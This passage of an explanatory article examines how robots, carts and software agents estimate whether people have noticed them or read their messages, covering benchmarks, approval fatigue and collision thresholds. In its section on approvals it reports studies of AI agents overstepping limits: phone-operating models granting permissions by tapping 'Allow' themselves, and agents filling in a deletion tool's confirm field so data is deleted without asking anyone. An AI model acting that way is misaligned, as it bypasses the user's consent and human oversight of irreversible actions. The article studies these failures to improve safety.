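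GPT-4o was right 87.5 per cent of the time. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a model built for robots, was right 59.0 per cent of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 56.2 per cent, while guessing would give about 50 per cent. An older Claude model lost many points by answering that a toy figure can't see. Eight of the nine models were much better at counting objects than at judging which way the figure faced. GPT-4o judged the figure's direction correctly 72.9 per cent of the time.

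Even with the best-scoring model, a cart would make many errors. If three in ten workers at a corner can see the cart, and the model is right 87.5 per cent of the time whether or not a worker can see it, then 75 per cent of its "yes" answers would be correct (0.875 × 0.3 / (0.875 × 0.3 + 0.125 × 0.7)). The other 25 per cent would be workers who could not see the cart.

In *Visuospatial Perspective Taking in Multimodal Language Models*, Prunty, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used drawings of a person in a room, seen from above, with a letter or number on the floor. In early trials, the models had trouble telling which way the person faced, so the researchers added an arrow showing the line of sight, which a real camera image would not have. With the arrow, OpenAI's o4-mini was right 98 or 99 per cent of the time about whether the person could see the symbol when the person faced the same way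 as the viewer or the opposite way. When the person faced roughly sideways, as workers at a crossing often do, its accuracy fell to 81 to 83 per cent. OpenAI's o3 scored between 75 and 79 per cent in every direction.

Judging how something looks from another position is harder still. In the same study, GPT-4o-mini named the symbol as the person would see it in 82 per cent of trials when the person faced roughly the same way as the viewer, but in only 7 per cent when they faced the opposite way. *Egocentric Bias in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that 91.3 per cent of the models tested did worse than guessing when asked what a toy monkey would see on a card. Three-quarters of their errors gave the camera's view instead. A cart usually doesn't need to work out how it looks to a worker, but it does need to use her viewpoint when telling her that it will pass on her left.

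### Several people at once

A worker may also know about a cart because a colleague told her. *ToM-SSI* (Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and Bulling, 2025) tests whether AI models can account for this, using pictures of up to four characters on a grid. Each character starts with some information, such as the ingredients of a dish, and can hear only characters standing nearby.

In one task, a cook who is missing two ingredients stands next to another cook, who names one of them. The model answers three questions: whether the first cook learned what the other said, which ingredient she still thinks she lacks, and whom she will approach next. A model that gets the first question wrong usually gets the other two wrong as well.

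Twenty people got all three answers right in 73 to 85 per cent of cases, depending on the task. The models generally did so in less than 30 per cent. They were fairly good at working out who heard what, but their scores fell when they also had to infer what the character believed, and fell again when they had to predict what she would do. The newest models tested, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, date from 2025, and stronger models may do better.

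The researchers also gave models the grid as text instead of a picture. GPT-4o did much better with text, especially on the questions about who heard what, while the smaller Qwen2-VL 7B did better with pictures. In Prunty and colleagues' version of the Director Task, models were also less accurate with pictures than with text. Results from written scenes may therefore overstate how well a model would do with a camera.

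### What a high score shows

A model that does well on the written tests can work out who knows what from an accurate account of events. This is useful for a cart system that already logs where people were and when the cart moved, particularly in situations its designers did not foresee. For example, the model could take into account that a worker had heard a radio message about the cart.

A high score on a theory-of-mind test doesn't always show that a model can reason about beliefs. *From Shortcuts to Reasoning* (2026) found that models can solve several popular tests with shortcuts instead, and proposed a way to detect such tests. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B scored only slightly above chance on a later test designed to be more balanced and to keep its questions out of the training data.

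The written tests also don't show that a model can produce the account itself from video. Zhang and colleagues gave nine models short silent animations of, for example, one triangle coaxing or mocking another. Each model described what was happening in a clip from 16 frames arranged in a single picture. Other AI models rated how much intention each description attributed to the triangles. The average was 2.31 out of 5, compared with 4.3 for adults in an earlier study, whose descriptions were rated by people. Four of the models also described the clips with the frames in reverse order, and their average score hardly changed. A cart's software has to be sensitive to order, because looking at the cart and then stepping back is very different behavior from stepping back and then looking.

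The tests also score each answer only as right or wrong. A cart needs to estimate how likely it is that a worker has noticed it, and a model that answers correctly 90 per cent of the time may assign just as much confidence to its wrong answers.

The most serious limitation is that many of the tests equate perceiving an event with knowing about it. PercepToM prompts the model to assume that characters perceive everything that happens where they are. That rule is sensible for a short story, but it does not account for inattentional blindness. A model that applied it to the basketball film would conclude that every viewer had noticed the woman, although nearly half did not.

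## Software agents and users who may not have read the message

A software agent, a program that uses an AI model to carry out tasks on a computer, often needs to know whether someone has taken in a message it posted, such as a warning, a plan or a request for permission. It usually cannot see the person's face, so it has to rely on records of what happened on the screen.

Suppose an agent is tidying a project folder and writes, "I will delete the 2023 drafts unless you object." Ten minutes pass without an objection. The user may have read the message and agreed, or she may be at lunch and not have seen it.

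In *Grounding in Communication*, Clark and Brennan (1991) describe how people in conversation establish that they have been understood, a process they call grounding. A speaker presents something, and the listener gives evidence of having understood it, until both believe that the listener has understood "to a criterion sufficient for current purposes". Before that, the listener may not have noticed that the speaker spoke, may have noticed without hearing the words correctly, or may have heard them without understanding what the speaker meant.

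Clark and Brennan argue that speakers look for positive evidence that they have been understood, because a speaker who only watched for signs of trouble would accept a great deal with little justification. The listener may nod or say "uh huh", give a reply that fits what was said, or simply keep paying attention. When exact details matter, people repeat them. Callers to British directory enquiries repeated the telephone number back more than 70 per cent of the time. In another exchange, a man gave his address as number forty-nine and the other person repeated "forty-one", which let him correct a mistake that a plain "yes" would have hidden.

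A speaker needs more evidence that a message got through when more is at stake. In *The Grounding Problem in Conversations With and Through Computers*, Brennan gives the example of someone arranging to meet a friend at a restaurant, who needs less evidence if he will be at the bar anyway. By that standard, ten minutes of silence might be enough for a software agent to rename a folder, but not to delete drafts that nobody can recover.

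### From delivered to answered

The table lists the records an agent might have, from the weakest evidence to the strongest.

| Record | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Delivered | The message reached her device | Whether she was there |
| Displayed | The message was on a screen | Whether anyone looked at it |
| Window in focus | She last clicked or typed in that window | Whether she has since left, or is looking at another part of it |
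| Scrolled past | Someone moved the page | Whether she read it or was looking for something else |
| Clicked "approve" | She noticed that something wanted an answer | Whether she read what it was |
| Replied with the specifics | She read those details | Whether she understands all the consequences |

A language model that assumes users have read whatever is displayed will misjudge what they know, even if it reasons well about other people's knowledge. People miss a lot of what is on a screen, even when their job is to watch it. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people supervised agents that operate websites, with the agent's plan on one side of the screen and its actions on the other. Eight participants described switching back and forth between the two, and often missed actions because the page changed so fast.

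Time spent is better evidence than focus, but it is hard to interpret. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people programming tasks to complete with a coding agent. In some tasks the agent's code contained an error that the automatic checks missed. Participants fixed this error in 28 of 71 tasks. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught it and 5.8 minutes where they did not, although part of the difference must be time spent repairing the code.

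Other signals were less useful, or misleading. Participants who caught the error left the keyboard idle for 62 per cent of the time, compared with 43 per cent for those who missed it, probably because they were reading. An agent that took typing as a sign of attention would have misjudged both groups. Eye tracking did not reliably show whether someone was checking properly. The 16 people who caught one such error and missed another looked at more points per minute when they caught it, but the comparison across all participants showed the opposite.

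Asking people how confident they are is not much better. Participants who missed the error still rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79 per cent of cases. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a new display that showed what a task required and what the agent had assumed. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but they were no more accurate.

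Asking people how thoroughly they checked is more useful. Participants in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues rated their thoroughness at 4.14 out of 5 on average when they caught the error and 3.49 when they missed it. But an agent would need to know a person's usual rating to interpret a new one, because people who generally rated themselves higher did not reliably check more than others.

### What habit does to a click

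Agents that write code or operate a computer often ask for permission before running a command or changing a file, and users usually approve. The AI company Anthropic reports in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 97 per cent of these requests.

That figure alone does not show how many people read the requests. If everybody read every request and rejected the 3 per cent that were bad, the approval rate would be 97 per cent, and every click would come from a user who had read the request. If users read only three requests in ten, rejected one in ten of those, and approved everything else, the approval rate would still be 97 per cent. But the probability that a user had read a request she approved would be 0.27 / 0.97, or about 0.28, compared with 0.30 before she clicked. Approval would then be very slight evidence that she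 had not read the request, and only a rejection would show that she had.

Anthropic's test with 1,053 paid testers suggests the second case is closer to the truth. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The testers knew someone was evaluating them, though not for what. The work was not their own, so developers protecting their own files might be more careful. Anthropic used the result to argue for replacing most requests with an automatic check, which blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

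The testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests, as approving became a habit. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue. An approval late in a long session is therefore weaker evidence that the user has read the request than one at the start, and an agent that asks about everything weakens the evidence it is trying to collect.

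People's own accounts of their attention are more favourable. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed software practitioners, of whom 47.7 per cent said they read requests carefully, 33.6 per cent said they skimmed them and 20.6 per cent said they approved them by default. A third reported becoming less careful over time.

Care in one task does not reliably carry over to another either. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61 per cent often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Among the other developers, 67 per cent did so, a difference small enough to be chance. An agent should not assume that a user who reviews its code carefully has also read its requests for approval.

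Some users read a request and still don't know what they are approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request told them too little, showing the command but not what it would do to their files. A one-line request to run a script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever is in the script. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), products today usually ask for approval by showing a raw command on a single line.

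The content of a request does affect whether people approve it when the request is in plain language. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people who do not work in software to supervise an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what they had asked for. The group that had to decide on every action approved 40 per cent of the overreaching ones. Thirty of the 34 people in that group allowed the assistant to ring the airport to confirm a flight, but only seven allowed it to post publicly that they were travelling. If they had all clicked without reading, they would have approved both equally often, so many of them must have been reading.

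When a user approves an action she never asked for, a software agent can't tell from her click whether she missed what the action was or read the message and liked the idea. The problem is similar when a worker sees the cart and keeps walking, because he acts like someone who hasn't noticed it.

Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent shows them, compared with 3 per cent of its individual requests. Some of these rejections probably come from users who have thought of something to add, but even they must have read at least part of the plan. Approval of a plan is therefore likely to be better evidence that the user has read it than approval of a command, although the approval covers only what the plan mentions.

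### Approvals that no person gave

A recorded approval may not have come from a person. *"Allow" to Achieve, Over-Privileged Inadvertently* (2026) tested AI models that operate a phone by tapping the screen. When a pop-up asked for a permission during a calendar task, one model tapped "Allow" in all 14 trials and another in 13 of 14. The phone would record the permission as granted even though its owner had never seen the request.

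Some tools that delete data have a similar weakness. They require a "confirm" field, but the AI model can fill it in itself. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Neither Side Confirms*, asked agents in several applications and toolkits to delete a note using such a tool. In five of them, the model filled in the field and the note was deleted without anyone being asked.

An agent's tool and the application that runs the agent can each ask the user for approval, but the tool has no way to detect whether the application has done so. Some tool authors leave out this step because they expect the application to ask. Of the 25 open-source applications that Yao and colleagues examined, 16 have no approval step by default. When they paired these applications with a sample of tools that can do irreversible damage, 60.7 per cent of the pairs would run the tool without requiring a person's approval.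 Adding seven commercial applications lowered the figure to 47.5 per cent. A designer who wants to use approvals as evidence that users have read a message needs a record of who gave each one, and on which screen.

### When an alert is worth the interruption

If each question takes some of the user's attention, an agent needs a way to decide when to ask. *Attention-Sensitive Alerting*, which Eric Horvitz and colleagues at Microsoft Research first presented in 1999, describes a way to decide this for messages such as email. The software estimates what the user is doing from about a dozen possibilities, such as writing something demanding, browsing documents or attending a meeting. Its evidence includes her calendar, the sound in the room, the application in focus and her use of the mouse and keyboard.

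Each kind of activity has a cost of interruption. The expected cost of an alert is the average of these costs, weighted by how probable each activity is. The value of the alert is the loss the user avoids by learning something now instead of the next time she checks her messages. The software sends the alert if the difference is positive:

net value = expected value of alerting now − expected cost of interrupting

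This approach assumes that an alert informs the user at once, but it does so only if she notices it. The group's later Notification Platform accounts for whether she does. For each device, it estimates the chance that an alert will get through and how much of the message will survive on a small screen, then picks the device and style of alert with the highest net value (Horvitz, Kadie and colleagues, 2003, *Models of Attention in Computing and Communication*).

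Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that a message is urgent, and that the user loses 3 points for every minute she doesn't know about an urgent message. She will next check her messages in ten minutes, so waiting loses her 0.2 × 3 × 10 = 6 points on average. A pop-up on her computer has a 60 per cent chance of being noticed and takes up 2 points' worth of attention. Ringing her phone has a 95 per cent chance of being noticed and takes up 3.5 points' worth. The net value is 0.6 × 6 − 2 = 1.6 for the pop-up and 0.95 × 6 − 3.5 = 2.2 for the phone, so the software should ring. If she will check her messages in five minutes, both values are negative (−0.2 and −0.65) and the software should wait.

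The platform can also hold a message until a better moment, but must deliver it before a fixed deadline. An agent could use this to save minor questions until the user finishes a paragraph. *Attention-Sensitive Alerting* includes a formula for grouping messages, since one longer interruption may disrupt the user less than several short ones.

These formulas count the distraction of each alert and the screen space it takes up as drawbacks, but leave out its effect on how the user treats the next one. The fall from 17 to 5 per cent among Anthropic's testers suggests that this effect is large. An agent that accounted for it would ask less often.

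Companies have already cut the number of approval requests. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* reports Anthropic's figure that letting Claude Code act freely inside an isolated part of the computer reduced them by 84 per cent. Anthropic has since made automatic checks the default for many of its users. Fewer requests should make each remaining click better evidence that the user read the request, but a user who was never asked to approve anything may not know what the agent did. In *When Should Users Check?* (2025), people who could take over from an agent at any time were still unsure when to look, and easily missed errors if they looked away.

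### A file that a colleague has open

An agent is about to overwrite the figures in a shared budget file. A colleague of its user opened the file ten minutes ago. The agent added a comment five minutes ago announcing the change.

Suppose a colleague opened a file before an agent announced a change to it in a comment. She has probably seen some of the file as it was when she opened it, but that is no evidence that she knows about the change. Assume there is a 50% chance that she is still working on the file, that 20% of people working on a file notice a new comment within five minutes, and that people who have left the file do not. The estimated probability that she knows about the change five minutes after the comment is then 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10.

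The agent now finds that she edited a cell a minute ago. She is certainly still working on the file, so the awareness estimate rises to 0.20. But the probability that she is working on it without knowing about the change rises from 0.40 to 0.80. An agent that tracked only the awareness estimate would treat the edit as reassuring, even though it doubled the risk that the agent will destroy an unaware person's work. The awareness estimate may need to be even lower than 0.20, since a person who had read the comment would probably have stopped editing or replied.

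The agent should first compare the current version of the file with the one it read earlier, which takes a moment and interrupts nobody. If nothing has changed, there is no saved work to lose; otherwise, the agent can find out exactly which cells she edited. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's automatic check works similarly. Before a command that could discard unsaved changes to a code project, it looks at the project's current status to see what the command would erase.

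Comparing versions of a spreadsheet can't reveal changes a user has made in an offline copy, or what she is about to type. The agent can find out by asking her directly: "I am about to replace column F with the September figures. Which of your changes should I keep?" If she answers "keep row 12", she has noticed the message, read it and understood what the agent will do. A thumbs-up shows much less, because she may be responding to something else. If she doesn't reply, the agent has learned very little and should not take her silence as permission.

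A general question such as "OK to update the file?" would take nearly as little effort but be much less useful, because the user could answer "yes" while thinking of a different update. With a specific question, as with repeating an address, a misunderstanding will show up in the answer.

If the agent overwrites the file while her screen still shows the old figures, she will have a false belief about its contents, like the worker behind the rack who believes the cart is still at the dock. She may copy the old figures into a report or save her version over the agent's.

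### People who do not know an agent is there

The colleague may also not know that an agent is working on the file, since only its user set it up. Agents now take notes in video calls, edit documents from their users' accounts and draft replies to email. Other people may read an agent's comment and think a person wrote it.

Users' ordinary behaviour is poor evidence of what they know. Most people on a call talk in much the same way whether or not they have noticed a note-taking agent, so by Bayes' rule an hour of normal conversation barely changes the agent's estimate of whether they have noticed it. The agent therefore has to rely on announcements.

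Zoom, Microsoft Teams and Google Meet notify participants when someone starts recording, and an agent that joins a call as a participant appears in the list of names. These notices count only as "displayed", not as read. Someone who dials in by phone can't see a list of names, and someone who joins late may miss a message posted in the chat at the start. An agent that captures the sound on its user's own computer may not appear in the call at all.

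The law covers some of these cases. The European Union's AI Act requires companies to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that the systems tell those people they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. A silent note-taker on a call may not count as interacting with the other people there. A California law in force since 2019 forbids using a bot to mislead people about being a bot in order to sell them something or influence their vote, which leaves out most office work. California and several other US states also require everyone's consent before someone records a private conversation, and that can apply to an agent that keeps a recording. Rules like these can require a notice, but they don't ensure that each person takes it in.

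Some users take more care when an agent's work reaches others. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who lets Claude Code write code for him without asking at each step, but checks each step when it reviews a colleague's code on his behalf. The colleague gets comments that a person has checked, but may not know that an agent drafted them.

On a call, an agent needs to estimate separately how likely each participant is to know it is there, starting near zero for anyone who joined after the announcement. A spoken announcement reaches people on the phone as well as those watching the screen, and the agent can repeat it when someone new joins. Asking "Is everyone happy for me to take notes?" is better than showing a banner because it invites an answer. But if one person says "sure" and the other five stay silent, the agent has good evidence about only one of them.

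## Deciding how to act when awareness is uncertain

A cart that estimates a 0.90 probability that a worker has noticed it must still choose whether to keep its speed or slow down. The right choice depends on that probability and on how serious each mistake would be.

Let c be the cost of slowing down, C the cost of a collision, u the probability that the worker has not noticed the cart, and q the chance that an unaware worker ends up in a collision the cart can no longer avoid. Keeping speed costs u × q × C on average, so it pays only if that is less than c:

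u < c / (q × C)

Suppose a collision is as bad as 10,000 slowdowns, and the cart would hit one in 20 unaware workers if it kept its speed. It should then keep its speed only if the probability that a worker hasn't noticed it is at most 1 / (0.05 × 10,000) = 0.002, so it must be at least 99.8 per cent sure that she has. If it is only 90 per cent sure, keeping its speed avoids one slowdown, but the expected harm from a collision is equal to 0.1 × 0.05 × 10,000 = 50 slowdowns.

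No method described so far brings the probability that a worker is unaware of the cart close to 0.002. In the earlier examples, that probability was 0.37 after a glance and 0.04 after a beep followed by a look. If three workers in ten have noticed the cart beforehand, reaching 0.002 would take six independent signs as strong as that glance. Several glances at a clock above the cart would not be independent, because they would all mislead the cart in the same way.

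The figure of 10,000 is also low, because 10,000 three-second slowdowns add up to a little over eight hours of one cart's time, and a serious injury is much worse than that. If a collision is as bad as a million slowdowns, the threshold falls to 0.00002.

The formula also leaves out workers who have noticed the cart and walk in front of it anyway. If one in 20,000 of them ended up in an unavoidable collision, the threshold would halve to 0.001. At one in 10,000, keeping speed would never be the better choice, however high the estimated probability that the worker had noticed the cart.

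The easiest quantity for a designer to change is q. If the cart approaches slowly enough to stop whenever someone steps out, q is close to zero. Once q is below one in 10,000, the threshold exceeds 1 and the cart can proceed whether or not the worker has noticed it.

### Counting on the other person to react

Planners often leave less room than this because they assume other people will help avoid a collision. Optimal Reciprocal Collision Avoidance, a widely used method, assumes everyone nearby follows the same rule for sharing the work of avoiding collisions. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formulas the company Mobileye published in 2017, assumes an oncoming driver will brake at some minimum rate after a set response time. IEEE 2846, a standard from 2022, lists the kinds of assumptions about other road users that such models need, including response times.

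Suppose a cart travelling at 2 metres a second meets a worker walking towards it at 1.5 metres a second. The cart takes half a second to start braking and then slows by 1 metre a second every second. It travels 2 × 0.5 + 2² / (2 × 1) = 3 metres and stops after 2.5 seconds. If she reacts within a second and stops in another half metre, she covers 2 metres, so a gap of 5 metres is enough.

If she never reacts, she walks 3.75 metres before the cart stops, and the gap has to be 6.75 metres. With only 5 metres, the cart would still be moving at about 0.9 metres a second when it reached her. In general, with cart speed v, braking delay t, braking rate a and walking speed w, the gap for someone who never reacts is:

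gap = v × t + v² / (2a) + w × (t + v / a)

For a gap of 5 metres, this gives a cart speed of about 1.5 metres a second. Covering the 5 metres at this lower speed takes about three-quarters of a second longer, but the cart no longer relies on her to react. She may still walk into it after it has stopped.

Systems that warn drivers of a collision ahead often use a fixed reaction time, whether the driver is watching the road or reading a phone. In *Modeling Drivers' Risk Perception via Attention to Improve Driving Assistance*, Biswas, Gideon and colleagues (2024) assume that a driver who looks away thinks the car ahead is still going at the speed she last saw. They multiply the difference between that speed and the true one by 1.8 and add the result to the warning distance. If the car ahead slows from 20 to 15 metres a second while she looks away, the warning distance grows by 9 metres.

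When a pedestrian appears suddenly, a car has no time to estimate whether she has noticed it. Tolksdorf, Muñoz Sánchez and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Pedestrian Safety Through Automated Emergency Steering*, built a test car for such cases. With fewer than three observations, its software assumes that the pedestrian will keep walking at the same velocity, so its response does not depend on her reacting. When it predicts a collision, it compares braking, steering within the lane and continuing, and picks the option with the lowest expected severity.

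Severity in the formula depends on kinetic energy, which rises with the square of speed, so the cost of a collision, C, falls as a machine slows. Halving the cart's speed cuts C to about a quarter and makes the threshold about four times as high. The drop in q raises the threshold further.

### Three policies for the same corner

An always-cautious cart behaves as if nobody has noticed it. Many industrial robot arms work this way under ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for robots that share space with people. In the work cells in *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026), a laser scanner measures the distance to the nearest person. The arm moves at full speed while that person is outside a warning field, slows steadily as they come closer, and stops when they enter an inner field. If the fields begin at 3 metres and 1 metre, the arm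 runs at half speed when the person is 2 metres away. The paper reduces the time lost to this caution by recording where people spend their time and redrawing the fields to suit, without estimating what anyone has noticed.

An added-caution cart starts from the same behaviour but slows further, leaves more room or beeps when it estimates that a worker has not noticed it. If it wrongly estimates that she has noticed it, she still has the ordinary protection. Fu and colleagues similarly limit the influence of their field-of-view estimate.

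A cart can also go faster or pass closer when it estimates that a person has probably noticed it. Haug and colleagues propose this for warehouses, where their awareness score would let robots slow down only for unaware people. If a robot wrongly judges that someone is aware of it, it will not slow down for a person who needs it to.

Suppose 1,000 workers reach the corner one at a time, and 300 have noticed the cart. The cart's estimator makes errors at the same rates as the learned network in the driving-simulator study, which classed 23 per cent of unnoticed road users as noticed and about 32 per cent of noticed ones as unnoticed. Slowing down cuts the chance of hitting an unaware worker from one in 20 to one in 10,000. Slowing further and beeping adds half the penalty of the first slowdown and removes the remaining risk.

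| Policy | Cost of slowing and beeping | Expected collisions | Total cost, in slowdowns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cautious | 1,000 | 0.07 | 1,700 |
| Added caution | 1,318 | 0.02 | 1,479 |
| Relaxed caution | 635 | 8.1 | 81,674 |

The relaxed-caution cart avoids 365 slowdowns but hits eight people. A much better estimator could make relaxed caution worthwhile. If it recognised half of the aware workers, it would have to misclassify fewer than about one in 2,300 unaware workers, and the operator would need to show that it met this limit.

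Relaxing caution is easier to justify when a mistake does little harm. Suppose a slow, light robot passes 20 centimetres closer to a person when it infers that she has noticed it. Suppose also that the worst likely result is brushing her elbow, and that this is as bad as 100 slowdowns. With q still at 0.05, the threshold is 0.2, which some existing detectors could meet.

### What relaxing caution has gained so far

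*Exploring Social Motion Latent Space and Human Awareness for Effective Robot Navigation* (Ansari, Tourani and colleagues, 2023) reports the clearest gains, in simulations where a robot crossed a circle among five moving people. The researchers told the robot which people were aware of it, and those people moved out of its way.

| Simulated people | What the robot assumed | Robot's travel time | Robot's path | Average closest distance |
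|---|---|---|---|---|
| All unaware | All unaware | 13.0 s | 10.69 m | 1.01 m |
| All aware | All unaware | 12.15 s | 10.18 m | 1.06 m |
| All aware | All aware | 10.38 s | 8.80 m | 0.93 m |

When people became aware of the robot, they gave way, which saved it 0.85 seconds. It saved another 1.77 seconds when it knew they would give way. The researchers also tested the robot when it mistook aware people for unaware ones, and it took longer but had no collisions. They did not report testing the more dangerous error, in which the robot assumes that unaware people have noticed it.

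Paulin, Fraichard and Reignier (2018), in *Human-Robot Motion*, describe a planner that predicts how much of a person's attention a robot would attract at each position, then looks for paths that neither distract nor startle the person. In a simulated museum, the least distracting path past a visitor looking at paintings was also the longest. Paulin and colleagues report no gain in speed and had not yet tested the planner with people. The abstract of their later article, *Using Human Attention to Address Human-Robot Motion*, describes the same aim. Haug and colleagues cite the group's work as further evidence that a robot can move more assertively when it knows people are looking at it, but the 2018 paper had a different aim.

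In the corridor experiment in *Safe and Efficient Navigation Considering Texting Pedestrians via Attention-Aware Cost-map Tuning*, 12 graduate students walked towards a robotic wheelchair, sometimes while texting. The robot kept a margin of 0.5 metres around the predicted path of anyone it classed as distracted and reduced it to 0.3 metres for everyone else. Participants rated its movement smoother than that of a version that used 0.5 metres for everybody (4.89 out of 7 against 4.14), but the trips took about the same time (16.9 seconds against 17.0).

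The reason for the higher rating is unclear. The robot moved farther to the side with the variable margin, and the researchers credit the wider margin around distracted people. But the other version used that wider margin for everyone, so the margin alone cannot explain the difference.

The paper's results and its description of the data are inconsistent about whether the larger group of test images showed attentive or distracted people. Depending on which is right, the share of people classed as attentive who were actually distracted was either about 0.028 or 0.08. Both rates are low enough for a threshold of 0.2, but about 14 and 40 times too high for a threshold of 0.002. "Attentive" also means only that a person does not appear to be texting.

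*Safe and Efficient Robot Action Planning in the Presence of Unconcerned Humans* (Amiri and Hosseinzadeh, 2025) describes a planner that estimates whether a person is "concerned", meaning both aware of the danger and willing to avoid it. A planner needs to know both to decide whether to slow down. To estimate this, the robot compares each step the person takes with the best step for a concerned person and the best step for an unconcerned one.

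The simulated person has 25 possible moves. The model assumes that she makes the best move half the time and otherwise picks one of the 25 at random, so she makes the best move with probability 0.52 and each other move with probability 0.02. If the best moves for a concerned and an unconcerned person differ, seeing her make the concerned person's best move once raises the estimated probability that she is concerned from 0.50 to 0.96. Seeing a second such move raises it to 0.9985.

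In theory, two steps are therefore enough to pass the threshold of 0.002. But a worker who sidestepped a puddle twice would produce the same estimate. The confidence comes from assuming that people calculate their best move, and a real person's two sidesteps are much weaker evidence. A probability of 0.9985 is useful only if 99.85 per cent of the people who get that score are in fact concerned.

Hu's *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference* (2026) makes the strongest case for relaxing caution. Like the shields described earlier, a safety filter overrides dangerous plans. Ordinary filters guard against anything the other party could physically do, which can leave the robot too defensive to finish its task. Hu's filter ignores explanations of the person's behaviour once their probability falls below a cut-off (0.2 in the paper's example).

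In that example, a car has not determined whether the person crossing the road is on foot or on a Segway. The model caps a pedestrian's speed at 2 metres a second and a rider's at 8. Once the car has ruled out a Segway, it only has to allow for up to 2 metres of movement in the next second.

A simulated opponent learned to defeat this reasoning by moving in ways that kept the car uncertain. Hu therefore simulates many encounters, counts the failures, and relies on the filter only when the car's inference is likely to be correct. This method certified more situations as safe than a test that ignored the quality of the inference. The guarantee applies only if real people behave like the simulated ones. Also, a cart that ruled out the possibility that a person had not noticed it when the probability was still 0.2 would be ignoring a probability 100 times the threshold derived above, although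 Hu's filter allows for its estimate changing as more observations come in.

These gains do not yet justify letting a cart drive faster past people it estimates have noticed it. The added-caution policy still uses the estimate, and engineers can check the cart's ordinary braking without establishing how people pay attention.

### What too much caution costs

Caution can do far more harm than one slowdown. A robot that plans for no cooperation in a dense crowd may find no safe route and stand still, which researchers call the freezing robot problem. In a warehouse, a stopped cart can block an aisle, and workers may climb over pallets or drive a forklift the wrong way to get past it. If stopping delays so many others that it does as much harm as 20 slowdowns, the threshold rises from 0.002 to 0.04, the level the cart reached after a beep and a look.

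Sudden braking can also cause collisions. According to the paper by Biswas, Gideon and colleagues, rear-end collisions make up more than a quarter of motor vehicle crashes each year. If one hard stop in 1,000 led to a rear-end collision as bad as the one the car was avoiding, that would add 10 to the cost of stopping and raise the threshold to 0.022. A car can avoid much of this risk by slowing early and gently, as in the example of the 5-metre gap.

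Needless warnings are also common, and people learn to ignore them. In a study described in the same paper, 37 people drove cars with collision warnings for four weeks. The cars gave 2,033 alerts, nearly one per hour of driving. In 92 per cent of cases, observers rated the alert a nuisance or judged a crash unlikely.

In the researchers' own test, 15 episodes needed a warning and 31 did not. The formula that accounted for the driver's attention caught 11 of the 15, compared with 6 for the ordinary formula, but it also gave 9 needless warnings instead of 5. The researchers conclude that it reduced false alarms, but it gave more of them than the ordinary formula did. A cart that takes extra care around people who seem unaware would face the same trade-off if it beeped at all of them, so it should usually slow down before it beeps.

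### Who does the waiting

In Ansari and colleagues' simulations, the robot's shorter path depends on people moving aside. In one example, its software ignores an aware person approaching from the left because it predicts that the person will yield. The results include the robot's travel time but not the people's, so they don't show whether the group as a whole saved time.

A planner that slows carts only for people facing away would make a warehouse's most attentive workers wait for carts all day. Workers might accept this if they could see that it helped them, but the savings go to whoever pays for the carts. Workers who learned the rule could also get through the aisle faster by facing away, and the cart would then lose its best evidence of whether they had noticed it.

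False-aware errors also put some people at more risk than others. The classifier that detects texting relies most on the right wrist, right elbow and neck, so it may miss someone who holds a phone in the left hand. It would probably also classify a worker talking on an earpiece as attentive. The robot would then leave her the narrower margin every time, and she would not know that its path was planned on the assumption that she would move.

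Goyal and colleagues measure the robot's share of the avoidance in each encounter, which they call "robot responsibility". An operator could record this measure and waiting time for each group of workers to see whether a faster cart was saving time or only shifting the delay to the people who had noticed it.

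## Testing systems that rely on being noticed

A cart may cross the same aisle 10,000 times without touching anyone, either because it always left itself room to stop or because workers stepped out of its way. The safety record would be the same in both cases, but in the second, the cart could hit the first worker who doesn't notice it.

Designers can make a system rely on being noticed without realizing it. Its planner may predict that people will step aside, or its braking distance may be based on a pedestrian reacting within a certain time. Some simulators move their pedestrians with Optimal Reciprocal Collision Avoidance, in which everyone helps avoid collisions, so testing a cart only in such a simulator doesn't show how it behaves around pedestrians who are unaware of it. To find this reliance, engineers can rerun the same crossings with simulated pedestrians who never notice the cart.

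### The never-notices test

1. Collect encounters, recorded or simulated, in which the machine and a person came close. Include those where nothing went wrong.
2. Find the moment when the person first slowed, turned or stepped aside, and replace the rest of their path with one that continues at the same speed in the same direction. The person also ignores beeps and lights.
3. Run the machine's own software against the new path, with the person facing away. Record any contact, the speed at contact and the smallest gap.
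4. Repeat the run with the person's head turned towards the machine for a second or two, so that the awareness estimate rises although the person still doesn't react.
5. Repeat it again with the awareness estimate fixed at zero.
6. Vary the person's speed, direction and starting time, and run everything again.

| Person faces away | Person faces the machine | Estimate fixed at zero | Likely explanation |
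|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | Safe | No reliance in this encounter |
| Safe | Contact | Safe | The machine trusts misleading looks |
| Contact | Contact | Safe | The estimate is too high even without a look |
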